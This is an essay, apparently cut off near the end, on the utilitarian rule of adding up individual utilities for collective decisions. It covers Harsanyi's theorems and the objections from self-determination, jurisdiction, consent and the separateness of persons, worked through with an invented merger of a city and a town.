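# Adding up utilities as a rule for collective decisions, and the objections from self-determination and consent

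## What the sum rule says and what it leaves out

A collective decision, such as one about taxes, a constitution or borders, binds everyone in a group, including the members who argued against it. The sum rule is one of the oldest and simplest principles for making such decisions well. To apply it, a group works out how good each option would be for each person, adds up the numbers, and chooses the option with the largest total. The rule is central to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham popularised in the late eighteenth century. Each person counts equally in the total, so a gain to a duke counts for no more than an equal gain to a labourer.

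Most critics of the rule accept that gains and losses matter, but they object that a total omits other things that seem to matter too, such as who had the right to decide, whether the losers agreed to their losses, and whether the people governed wanted to be governed that way. In an invented example, a city of 9,000 people is considering whether to absorb a neighbouring town of 1,000. The city would gain, the town would lose, and the town objects.

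### Choice rules and utilities

Social choice theory is the formal study of collective decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a social choice rule, which it calls an "aggregation rule", as a function that assigns a collective decision to each possible combination of individual inputs. Majority rule is one such function, with votes as its inputs. Dictatorship, where the output always matches one fixed person's vote, is another, so calling something a social choice rule does not imply that it is a good one. The definition also takes the set of individuals as given, so majority rule cannot settle who should vote on the merger. If all 10,000 people vote and everyone votes for their own side, the merger passes by 9,000 to 1,000; if only the town votes, it fails unanimously.

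The sum rule adds up people's utilities. A utility is a number that measures how good an option is for a person or how strongly the person prefers it, and the two can differ. Bentham meant happiness, understood as pleasure and the absence of pain. *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings* (d'Aspremont 1985) traces how economists after Vilfredo Pareto moved away from this. They kept only the order of preference that a person's actual or hypothetical choices reveal, and dropped any notion of satisfaction behind the choices.

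Scholars dispute whether utilitarian philosophers made the same move. The economist Amartya Sen has attributed a desire-based view of utility to Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the late nineteenth century. Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's Misleading Conception of Utilitarianism*, replies with passages in which Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Sidgwick all define the goal as happiness. These passages seem to settle the question for those three, but not for later utilitarians. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, point out that R. M. Hare defined utility by desires and John Harsanyi by choices.

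The difference between happiness and satisfied preferences matters in the merger. A resident might have a strong preference for the town to stay independent, even though her daily life would be just as pleasant after the merger. She would lose nothing if utility is measured by happiness, but she may be among the biggest losers if it is measured by satisfied preferences.

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is a scale built from a person's choices between gambles. Suppose the same resident likes independence best, a loose federation with the city second, and full merger least. We set independence at 1 and merger at 0, then offer her either federation for certain or a gamble that yields independence with probability p and merger otherwise. If she has no preference between the two when p = 0.7, federation gets a utility of 0.7. The endpoints are arbitrary, so a scale from 20 to 120, with federation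 at 90, would represent her choices just as well. The scale therefore shows how large one of her gains is relative to another, but not relative to anyone else's. Harsanyi nonetheless used such scales in his theorems in favour of adding utilities.

### From Bentham's instruction to a formula

In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham defined a community's interest as "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". If he is right, adding up those interests looks more like a matter of definition than a moral choice.

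In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham explains how to calculate the sum. A legislator starts with one person whom the act affects, lists the pleasures and pains it produces at first and those that follow from them, and values each by features such as its intensity, duration and certainty. Subtracting the total pain from the total pleasure gives the balance for that person. The legislator does the same for everyone else concerned, then compares the sum of the good balances with the sum of the bad ones. Bentham did not expect legislators to go through all this before every decision, but he thought of it as a standard that actual reasoning could approach more or less closely.

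In modern notation the pleasures and pains disappear and only the final numbers remain. For a fixed population of n people, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, state the rule as follows, where uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i under option x:

x is at least as good as y exactly when u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x) ≥ u₁(y) + u₂(y) + … + uₙ(y).

The sum rule requires interpersonal comparisons, which are judgements about whether one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss. Whether anyone can make these judgements is a separate dispute.

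The Pareto principle is much weaker and avoids them. It holds that an option is socially better than another if everyone prefers it. The strong form adds that an option is better if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the other. A companion condition, Pareto indifference, ranks two options as equally good when each person is as well off under one as under the other. The sum rule satisfies all three conditions. But the Pareto principle does not rank two options when one person gains and another loses, as happens in nearly every decision people fight about.

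### Sen's three parts

Sen has repeatedly divided utilitarianism into three claims that one can accept or reject separately.

- Welfarism is the view that options should be ranked only by the utilities people have in them.
- Sum-ranking is the view that the way to combine those utilities is to add them.
- Consequentialism is the view that the right action, law or institution is the one with the best resulting state of affairs.

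Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams describe each claim as a decision to discard information. Welfarism reduces everything one might know about n people to n numbers. Sum-ranking then adds those numbers into a single total, which doesn't show how much each person has. Consequentialism extends this loss from judging situations to judging conduct. Sen and Williams observe that once an act's effect on the total is known, it makes no difference who is doing what to whom.

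Welfarism does not require adding up utilities. The maximin rule, for example, is as welfarist as the sum rule, but it ranks options by the utility of the worst-off person. Welfarism also does not specify what utility is. Ng (1990) distinguishes "preference welfarism" from "welfare welfarism", which counts happiness.

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) objects to sum-ranking in particular. He imagines dividing a fixed income between a disabled person and a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. The sum rule assigns the larger income to the wizard, so the disabled person gets less income as well as less utility from any given income. Defenders can partly answer that an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson note, so the sum rule tends to favour more equal incomes. This is true and important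 in practice, but it concerns the distribution of money. The rule still attaches no value to an equal distribution of utility.

### Self-determination, jurisdiction and consent

The ideas that critics bring against the sum belong mostly to political philosophy, and people often run them together.

Self-determination is a person's or a people's control over their own affairs, valued apart from its results. A town appeals to self-determination when it wants to run its own schools even though it admits the city would run them slightly better. Anna Stilz's *Territorial sovereignty*, a qualified defence of a world divided into states, treats collective self-determination as a core value, alongside basic justice and people's occupancy of the places where they live.

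Jurisdiction is a body's right to make binding decisions over particular people, places or matters. A Canadian province, for example, has jurisdiction over education only within its own borders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Territorial Rights and Territorial Justice* distinguishes this ordinary power to make and enforce laws from "meta-jurisdictional" powers, which change who has jurisdiction, for example when a region secedes or two states unite. The town and the city disagree about a meta-jurisdictional power.

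Actual consent is agreement that a person has given and could have refused. A resident who votes for the merger in a referendum that could have stopped it has given actual consent, but one who votes against it and loses has not, even though the town as a body has agreed. Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person would have given under stated ideal conditions. In John Locke's theory of the state, as the encyclopedia entry summarises it, people without a government "are imagined to agree" to set one up. John Rawls likewise asked what principles people would choose if they did not know who in society they were going to be. Sen found it "very unclear" what they would choose. This is a standing weakness of hypothetical consent, because the answer depends on how the theorist describes the ideal conditions.

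### The merger in numbers

Utility here means how good an option is for a person, counting everything in that person's life. All 10,000 people start at 50, for a total of 500,000. The merger raises each of the 9,000 city residents to 52 and lowers each of the 1,000 town residents to 40. The city gains 18,000 and the town loses 10,000, so the total rises by 8,000, to 508,000.

Suppose the city compensates the town, and assume for simplicity that utility transfers one for one, although money does not really work like this. If each city resident hands over 1.2 units, the town receives 10,800 units, or 10.8 per resident. Everyone ends at 50.8. The town might vote for this deal, or the city might impose it without asking.

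| Option | Each city resident | Each town resident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 50 | 50 | 500,000 |
| Merger without compensation | 52 | 40 | 508,000 |
| Merger with compensation, after the town votes for it | 50.8 | 50.8 | 508,000 |
| Merger with compensation, imposed on the town | 50.8 | 50.8 | 508,000 |

The sum rule ranks all three mergers equally and above the status quo. Compensating the town makes no difference to the ranking, because a one-for-one transfer does not change the total. Someone who finds this unacceptable can reject sum-ranking and remain a welfarist. Maximin ranks the compensated mergers first (50.8), no merger second (50) and the uncompensated merger last (40). A milder alternative is to add the square roots of the utilities, which gives extra weight to people with less. The totals are then about 70,711 for no merger, 71,224 for the uncompensated merger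 and 71,274 for the compensated ones. Under this rule the city should pay, but merging without paying still ranks above leaving the town alone, so giving some weight to equality does not by itself protect the town.

The last two rows raise a different problem. Their utilities are identical, so no welfarist rule can rank one above the other. Anyone who says the vote made the merger better therefore rejects welfarism. The vote also marks the difference between actual and hypothetical consent. A city that imposes the deal can plausibly claim that the residents would have agreed, since each of them gains 0.8, but not that they did agree.

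Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002) give a serious welfarist reply in *In Defense of Welfarism*. Their condition of minimal individual goodness says that if one option is better than another, it must be better for at least one person. Ranking the voted merger above the imposed one, with everyone at 50.8 in both, violates this condition because the improvement benefits nobody. In their terms, it is an empty gesture. They also show that three conditions are enough to imply welfarism. If a method ranks options whatever the facts turn out to be, compares any two options using only information about those two, and satisfies Pareto indifference, it must ignore all non-welfare information. Their examples of such information include whether democratic institutions exist. Someone who wants the vote to count in its own right has to give up one of these three conditions, and Pareto indifference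 is the obvious candidate.

The same paper discusses a case of Sen's that is similar in structure to the last two rows. One person is poor and hungry, with a utility of 40, and another is rich, with a utility of 100. Giving some of the rich person's food to the poor one would put the poor person at 70 and the rich person at 80. Sen stipulates that letting the poor person, a sadist, torture the rich one would produce the same utilities. A welfarist has to rank the two changes as equally good. Blackorby and colleagues respond that our horror at torture rests on beliefs about what torture does to people, and that the example requires us to set those beliefs aside. This is a fairly convincing reply about torture, since it is hard to believe that torturing someone could make up for a lack of food.

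It is less convincing about the merger. Being overruled may itself be bad for people, so that the town would end below 50.8, but the example can account for this. Suppose being overruled lowers each town resident's utility by 3 units, or 3,000 in all, and the city gains the same 3,000 by skipping months of negotiation and a referendum campaign. The payments can then be adjusted until everyone is at 50.8 again. Nothing in this story is far-fetched, and many people will still think that the imposed merger wronged the town.

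Under the sum rule, and under welfarism in general, it makes no difference who was entitled to decide. If the council of a third city, two hundred miles away, ordered the merger instead of the city council and arranged the same payments, the ranking would be the same as long as the utilities were. A critic could agree that the merged situation is the best one available, and even that adding utilities is the right way to establish this, but still reject consequentialism by holding that the distant council had no right to bring it about.

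A weaker version of the jurisdiction objection gives up welfarism but keeps consequentialism. It counts "imposed by a body with no right to do so" as a bad feature of the resulting situation. The weaker and stronger versions differ when one wrongful annexation would prevent two others. On the weaker version, it may be right to go ahead because the result contains fewer wrongs, whereas the lack of jurisdiction can still be decisive on the stronger one.

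Sen and Williams trace part of the trouble to an assumption prior to the three claims. They argue that utilitarianism, used as a guide to public policy, assumes a single supreme body that chooses for the whole society, though a state can exist without one. Bentham does address his instructions to "the legislator", whose authority he takes for granted. Utilitarians can answer that dividing power may itself produce a larger sum. For instance, giving towns a veto might do so because cities tend to overestimate what annexation will bring. But that would justify the town's jurisdiction only as long as it increased total utility, and the residents who object to the merger presumably think their claim is firmer than that.

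## The case for adding up utilities

Bentham told legislators to add up the balances of everyone affected, but he did not explain why adding is the right way to combine them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, find that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare also took the adding for granted when they argued for utilitarianism. Adding needs a justification because other formulas also go up when someone gains and nobody loses. For example, adding the square roots of people's utilities does so too, but it can rank options differently from the plain sum. The best-known argument for the plain sum is from the economist John Harsanyi (1955), who derived it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* from assumptions about ranking gambles that were already standard in economics.

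### Three assumptions about gambles

A council that votes for a merger cannot be sure what it will get. It accepts some chance of lower taxes and better buses along with some chance of years of confusion. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is about options of this kind, and it rests on three assumptions. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over the outcomes. Society also ranks gambles by expected utility, on a scale of its own. And society respects the Pareto principle for gambles, in its strong form and with Pareto indifference included. It follows that

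V(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x),

where V is society's utility, each uᵢ is a person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, and each weight aᵢ is a positive number.

"Society" here stands for a ranking of options as better or worse for the group, which need not come from a council or a state. Harsanyi wrote about what people prefer, whereas Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write about what is better for them, but the proof is the same.

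Expected utility rests on four axioms. A ranking must compare any two gambles (completeness), must place A above C if it places A above B and B above C (transitivity), and must not treat any outcome as infinitely better or worse than another (continuity). The fourth axiom, independence, is the most important. It requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when both are combined with the same chance of the same third outcome. Suppose federation is better than merger, but a court has a 30% chance of striking down whichever one the council picks. If the court did so, the result would be the same in both cases, so federation should still be better than merger.

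It is less obvious why a group should satisfy these axioms. Tobias Baumann, commenting on West's (2020) popular account of the theorem, *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, asks why anyone should care whether a group is rational in this sense. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, answer that a rule for combining rational preferences should preserve their rationality. A more practical answer is that a group that violates independence can make a plan and later want to abandon it, even though nothing has happened that the group didn't foresee.

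The Pareto principle has a moral motive. If a policy gives everyone a better prospect, someone who still opposes it must be serving something other than those people's interests. Harsanyi, as quoted by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, wanted a ranking that left no room for "the separate interests of a superindividual state". The essay *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem* expresses the same thought more personally, as a concern with "how to help others get what benefits them".

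### The proof

1. Describe each gamble p by a list of numbers, one for each person's expected utility: (U₁(p), …, Uₙ(p)).
2. If two gambles have the same list, they are equally good for everyone, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good for society. Social value therefore depends only on the list. Call it W(U₁, …, Uₙ).
3. Now mix two gambles, so that p happens with probability α and q happens otherwise. Each person's expected utility from the mixture is αUᵢ(p) + (1 − α)Uᵢ(q). Society also uses expected utility, so the mixture's social value is α times the value of p plus (1 − α) times the value of q. Mixing two lists thus mixes their social values in the same proportions. Only a function without any curvature behaves like this, so W must be a weighted sum of the individual numbers, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.
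4. Raise one person's expected utility and leave everyone else's alone. By the Pareto principle the result is better for society, so that person's weight must be positive.

The last step needs the full strength of the principle, as Mongin (1994) shows in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. If society only has to be indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is, the weights can have any sign, so society could count a person's gains as losses. If it must also rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight can be negative, but some may be zero.

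Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which two people, Ann and Bob, will each receive a fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so for each of them a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. To add numbers to their example, suppose Ann is indifferent between an apple and a gamble with a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. An apple then has utility 0.6 for her. Suppose a strawberry likewise has utility 0.8 for Bob. On society's scale, giving both of them bananas is worth 1, giving both coconuts is worth 0, and giving one a banana and the other a coconut is worth 0.5, whoever gets the banana. We want to find x, the social value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

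Consider two gambles on the toss of a coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Ann's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win together | Ann: apple, Bob: strawberry | Both: coconut | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Win separately | Ann: apple, Bob: coconut | Ann: coconut, Bob: strawberry | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The lists are identical, so the two gambles are equally good. Winning together is worth half of x, since tails is worth nothing. In winning separately, heads gives Bob a coconut whatever happens to Ann, and Ann is indifferent between her apple and a 60% chance of a banana, so heads is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. By the same reasoning, tails is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The whole gamble is worth the average, 0.35. So x is 0.7, which is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8, the weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's.

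This version of the proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Bob. Harsanyi relied on the same assumption in 1955 but, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, did not state it until 1992. The assumption fails for the merger, since the city cannot merge with a town that stays independent. Later proofs do not use it, but without it more than one set of weights may fit the same ranking.

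Critics who value equality can object to treating the two gambles as equally good. In the first, Ann and Bob win or lose together, so they always do roughly as well as each other. In the second, only one of them gets a coconut. A defender can ask who benefits from winning together, since Ann's chances are the same in both gambles, and so are Bob's.

Maximin, which scores an outcome by the lowest utility anyone gets from it, illustrates the problem with rejecting the sum. Suppose a town resident gives independence a utility of 1 and merger 0, a city resident does the reverse, and both give a clumsy federation 0.4. Maximin scores independence and merger at 0 and the federation at 0.4. A society that maximises the expected score will therefore choose the federation over a coin toss between independence and merger, even though both residents prefer the coin toss, which gives each an expected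 utility of 0.5. Society could respect their shared preference by applying maximin to expected utilities instead. But the coin toss would then score 0.5, making it better than either of its possible outcomes, which violates the independence axiom. Harsanyi's theorem implies that every alternative to a weighted sum of these utilities violates at least one of his assumptions.

A more damaging restriction is that everyone has to agree on the probabilities. Two men may both prefer a duel to a truce because each is 90% sure that he will win. They cannot both be right, so their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight. Peitler and Schlag report that when beliefs differ as well as tastes, society cannot in general satisfy both the Pareto principle and expected utility. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* adds that people often face uncertainty with no idea of the probabilities,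 a problem that its own version of the theorem aims to avoid. In a merger, the town and the city will probably disagree about what will happen as well as about what they want.

### Equal weights and the impartial observer

The theorem yields positive weights, but they need not be equal. In the merger without compensation, the city gains 18,000 units of utility and the town loses 10,000. If society gives each town resident twice the weight of a city resident, the loss counts as 20,000 and the merger fails. Any weight more than 1.8 times a city resident's has this effect, and such weights are consistent with Harsanyi's three assumptions.

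Equal weights mean something only after we have put both people's utilities on a common scale. If Ann has a weight of 3 and Bob a weight of 1, we can multiply all of Ann's utilities by 3 and then give both a weight of 1. The new scale fits Ann's choices between gambles just as well as the old one, and every term in the sum is the same as before, so the rule still balances her interests against Bob's in the same way.

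Gustafsson and Kowalczyk therefore add a principle of impartiality, which holds that an outcome becomes neither better nor worse when people trade levels of well-being. If Ann is at 40 and Bob at 60, the outcome would be equally good with Ann at 60 and Bob at 40. Together with the theorem, this implies that a given level of well-being adds the same amount to an outcome's value whoever has it, apart from a constant that cancels out in every comparison. The principle assumes that we can tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off.

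West considers two people and three outcomes, with utilities (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Impartiality implies that (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally good, so a coin toss between them is as good as either. The toss gives each person an expected utility of 1, so each is indifferent between the toss and (1, 1). The Pareto principle then implies that the toss and (1, 1) are equally good for society. Hence (1, 1) is as good as (2, 0), and only the total utility matters.

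Mongin points out that we cannot state the demand for symmetry using only one fixed set of preferences. We have to ask how society would rank the same options if Ann and Bob swapped utilities, and require the same ranking. Other theorists reach equal weights differently. Peitler and Schlag, for example, scale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

Harsanyi first published a separate argument for impartiality in 1953. In it, an observer chooses between two societies and has an equal chance of taking anyone's place in the one she chooses. She would take on that person's tastes and character as well as their circumstances, so when she imagines being Ann, she ranks gambles as Ann does. Her own choices follow expected utility. With n people, each place has a probability of 1/n, so a society's value to her is the average of its members' utilities. For a fixed population, the average and the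 sum give the same ranking.

An observer facing the uncompensated merger has a 90% chance of being a city resident with a utility of 52 and a 10% chance of being a town resident with a utility of 40. Her expected utility is 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 40 = 50.8, compared with 50 if nothing changes, so she chooses the merger.

This example shows how the argument works, but its numbers are already on a common scale. Ann's preferences determine how the observer ranks apples and bananas as Ann, but not whether the observer would rather be Ann with a banana or Bob with one. The observer has to make that comparison herself, and in doing so she decides how large Ann's gains are relative to Bob's. An equal chance of being anyone gives equal weights only after she has decided this.

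John Rawls reached a different result from a similar thought experiment. His chooser is not allowed to use probabilities and judges each society by its worst position (the maximin rule), so she rejects the merger, which would leave some people at 40. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi. They have a good case if the numbers are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, because these already reflect how much the observer dislikes risk, and maximin would add extreme caution on top of that. If the numbers measure well-being, a cautious observer could reasonably reject the merger. Whether her choice ranks the outcomes correctly is a separate question from whether it could also count as the residents' consent.

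### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond challenged the theorem in 1967 by questioning whether society's preferences should satisfy independence. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) sets out his example. A government has one indivisible good to give to one of two identical people, A and B. It can give the good to A or toss a coin to decide who gets it. Giving the good to A produces utilities of (1, 0), and the coin toss produces either (1, 0) or (0, 1). These outcomes are equally good, so by independence the toss is no better than giving the good to A. Many people think the toss is better because it gives B a fair chance.

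Epstein and Segal turn this judgement into an alternative theorem. They keep expected utility for individuals and a strong Pareto principle, but replace independence for society with two other conditions. The first, which is weaker than independence, is that if gambles p and q are equally good, then a one-third chance of p with a two-thirds chance of q is as good as the reverse. The second, which contradicts independence, is that if people disagree about which of two equally good gambles is better for them, society prefers a fair coin toss between the two. Social value is then a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, such as U₁ + U₂ + U₁U₂. With this function, giving the good to A scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and the coin toss scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25.

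Harsanyi replied in 1975 that if artificial randomisation had moral value, it would lead to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent but still defend the preference for randomising. Suppose A would benefit slightly more from the good, so that under the simple function above, giving it to A scores 1.1 and giving it to B scores 1. A coin toss scores 0.55 + 0.5 + 0.275 = 1.325, so the government should toss the coin, even though it may end up with the outcome it considers worse. Some people will find this acceptable when the difference is small, and it is roughly what a hospital would do if it drew lots among patients with similar needs.

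A deeper difficulty appears after the toss. Suppose the coin comes up for A. The government can now give A the good or toss again, and it ranks another toss higher. It will never hand over the good unless it also takes into account that B has already had a chance. But then the value of A's having the good depends on how A came to have it.

A defender of the sum can accept this and include the history in people's utilities. If losing a fair toss is better for B than being passed over, say by 0.1, the toss produces a total of 1.1 and the sum rule favours it. This is a good answer if B would be better off for having had the chance, but it does not answer someone who thinks B was owed a chance whether or not it did B any good. That person has a coherent reason to reject independence for society, which Harsanyi's proof requires.

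### Is it well-being that society should add?

Amartya Sen accepted the theorem's mathematics but denied that the theorem supports utilitarianism, an objection the economist John Weymark later developed. The theorem is about von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which come from choices between gambles. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, which those utilities may not measure.

Suppose we can measure well-being from 0 to 100, and everyone is cautious enough to be indifferent between 25 for certain and a coin toss between 100 and 0. The square root of well-being would represent this attitude, since √25 = 5 is halfway between √0 = 0 and √100 = 10. If one society has one person at 100 and another at 0, and a second society has both at 25, the sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities is 10 in each, so by Harsanyi's theorem they are equally good. But total well-being is 100 in the first and only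 50 in the second. Adding up the square roots of well-being therefore gives different results from adding up well-being itself, yet it satisfies all of Harsanyi's assumptions if people are cautious in this way. Philosophers call this square-root rule a form of prioritarianism, the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

Sen complained that there was "no independent concept of individual utilities" in Harsanyi's result. Weymark added that the linearity of the social formula has no significance in itself. If gambles are set aside, any rescaling that keeps a person's options in the same order represents the same preferences, and most rescalings would make the formula nonlinear. Harsanyi answered that Sen proposed to choose policies exactly as a utilitarian would but refused to call the numbers welfare, which Harsanyi described as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage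 operation".

Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (2017), concedes that Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but argues that he was right not to accept it. She imagines movers storing cubic packages. They can all see which of two packages is bigger, but they can't say whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide until they decide whether they mean twice the side length, face area or volume. Greaves thinks that talk of well-being before the 1940s was similarly imprecise. People could say that one life was better than another, and sometimes that one gain was larger than another, but their usage did not single out one exact scale. Harsanyi chose a scale based on gambles. In her view, he made a vague word precise, much as physicists did with "mass" after the theory of relativity, rather than replacing the concept with a different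 one.

Given Greaves's argument, critics need to say what other scale they have in mind. They could count the just-noticeable steps of pleasure between two states, or measure whatever in the brain turns out to produce happiness. But we have no particular reason to expect ten small steps near the top of such a scale to matter as much as ten near the bottom. A scale based on gambles at least reflects how much people have at stake, since it measures what risks are worth taking to get from one outcome to another. Greaves is tentative about the linguistic question, and she accepts that at this stage Harsanyi has established only a weighted sum.

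This seems a good defence of Harsanyi against the charge that he confused two things, but it is less useful to someone who hoped the theorem would refute prioritarianism. If "well-being" can refer to several scales, a prioritarian can choose one on which the square-root rule gives extra weight to the worse off, and the same policy will count as utilitarian on Harsanyi's scale and prioritarian on hers. Whichever scale is called well-being, the theorem still ties the right attitude to inequality between people to the right attitude to risk within one person's life, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk emphasise. If it makes sense for one person to accept a 10% chance of losing 10 units for a 90% chance of gaining 2, it makes sense for society to impose a loss of 10 on one person in ten so that the other nine gain 2 each. Critics can reasonably doubt this step from one person's risks to losses imposed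 on others, because a gambler who loses had a chance of winning, while a town resident who loses from the merger may never have had any chance of being in the city.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer Sen while granting him an independent measure of well-being. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless options by the sum of this measure across people, and they assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility must rank riskless options in the same order as the independent measure, but at the outset it may be any increasing function of that measure, linear or not.

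The assumption about extending the ranking rules out a curved relation between von Neumann-Morgenstern utility and well-being. For the old-fashioned utilitarian, moving one unit of well-being from Ann to Bob never makes an option better or worse, however much each of them has. Harsanyi's theorem represents the same ranking as a weighted sum of their von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. The two sums can rank all options the same way only if an extra unit of well-being always adds the same amount to the weighted sum, so the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale must be a straight-line function of the independent scale of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that anyone else who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must also rank options by a weighted sum of well-being, though not necessarily with equal weights.

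Fleurbaey and Mongin's argument is weak where it assumes that the extension exists. If people are cautious about well-being, as in the square-root example, the extension does not exist, and a utilitarian who adds up well-being will sometimes impose gambles that everyone would rather avoid. So the result shows that Harsanyi's conditions and classical utilitarianism are compatible only if people are neutral about risks to their well-being. They say they aim to answer Sen's criticism, not to justify utilitarianism. Greaves objects instead that if there was never a definite independent measure, the symbols Fleurbaey and Mongin introduce for it do not refer to anything in particular.

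### A ranking without a ruler

In Sen's terms, Harsanyi's theorems are an argument for sum-ranking, not for consequentialism. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on West's essay, complains that they give no reason to maximise anything. One could accept every step of the proof and still hold that some ways of reaching the best outcome are wrong.

The theorems also don't establish who may act on the ranking. The voted merger and the imposed one have identical lists of utilities, so they count as equally good from the second step of the proof onwards. If the city tossed Diamond's coin to decide whether to annex the town, the residents would have a fair chance of staying independent but still no say in the decision. The impartial observer can rank the merger above the status quo, at 50.8 to 50, without having a view on whether the city council has the right to order it.

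## The case from individual rights and consent

Suppose the city council accepts the case for adding up utilities and orders the merger without compensation. A town resident whose utility has dropped from 50 to 40 can complain that she was made worse off so that others could gain, and that nobody asked whether she would accept the loss. Defenders of individual rights connect the two complaints by arguing that gains to her might make up for the loss, but since the gains go to others, only her agreement could entitle the council to impose it.

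### The separateness of persons

Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In his account, it extends to society a kind of reasoning that is sensible for one person, such as a patient who puts up with an hour of drilling to avoid weeks of toothache. If one person may balance losses against gains over a lifetime, it seems that a society may balance them across its members. Utilitarians have pictured an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were her own, combines them into one system, and works out how to satisfy as much of it as possible. Rawls objects that this treats many people as if they were one.

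The distinction matters because the patient who sits in the dentist's chair is the same person who later has no toothache. When a town resident loses 10 units and six city residents gain 2 each, the total also rises, but the town resident receives none of the 12 units. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made this point about anyone sacrificed for others: "He does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Nozick held that no larger social being exists that could bear the loss and enjoy the gain. Sen and Williams compare the utilitarian's interest in individuals to the interest a researcher studying national petrol consumption takes in individual petrol tanks.

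Thomas Nagel turned the idea into a method, which is to look at each option from each person's point of view and choose the one that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. Each town resident would lose 10 units from the uncompensated merger, while each city resident would lose 2 if it were cancelled. The merger therefore fails under this method, and would still fail if the city had nine million residents.

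Rawls's diagnosis does not fit every argument for adding up utilities. He allows that extending one person's prudence to society is only the most natural route to utilitarianism. Harsanyi's theorem is another, since its Pareto principle starts from what is better for each separate person. But Harsanyi also assumed that society should rank gambles as a single rational person would, and critics who share Rawls's worry have good reason to examine that assumption closely.

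Utilitarians reply that they can weigh people against each other without treating them as interchangeable. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, imagine Connie, who has enough antivenom to save only one of two poisoned people. Total well-being will be the same whichever one she saves, so she feels indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. They argue that Connie is making a mistake, but not one that utilitarianism commits her to. A utilitarian can hold that each person's happiness is a distinct good, in which case Connie should feel torn and should regret the other person's death for that person's sake. Similarly, an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others can still mourn the one she ruined.

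This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians see people as containers for happiness. But it changes how a decision-maker should feel without changing what she should do, so a council that deeply regrets what the merger does to the town will still go ahead with it.

Chappell and Meissner also challenge the demand for compensation. Taxes on the rich that pay for help to the poor burden some people to benefit others, and most critics of utilitarianism support such taxes. The philosopher David Brink notes that Rawls's own theory often requires uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. So imposing an uncompensated loss can't always be wrong, unless we are willing to give up most of what modern states do. Chappell and Meissner add that if morality requires us to accept a loss, we need no veto over it, because using the veto would be wrong.

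The last step needs further argument, because whether someone ought to accept a cost and whether others may force it on her are different questions. A man with a spare room may have a duty to take in neighbours whose house has flooded, but it doesn't follow that they may break in and use the room while he is away. A utilitarian can link the two questions by assuming that anyone may do whatever produces the best result, but the critic disputes that assumption.

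A more radical reply questions how unified a single life is. *Rawls Political Ontology* (2005) contrasts Rawls with Derek Parfit, who was willing to compare the relation between different people to the relation between stages of one person's life. If a child and the old woman she becomes share only some memories and traits, a miserable childhood for the sake of a comfortable old age begins to look like sacrificing one person for another. But this could make us more cautious about trade-offs within a life rather than less cautious about trade-offs between lives.

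### Rights as side constraints

Nozick concluded that individuals have rights that others may not violate to increase total utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains, he thought these rights come before any social contract and bind governments as much as private people, so a city council can't acquire a power over residents that no individual could have had.

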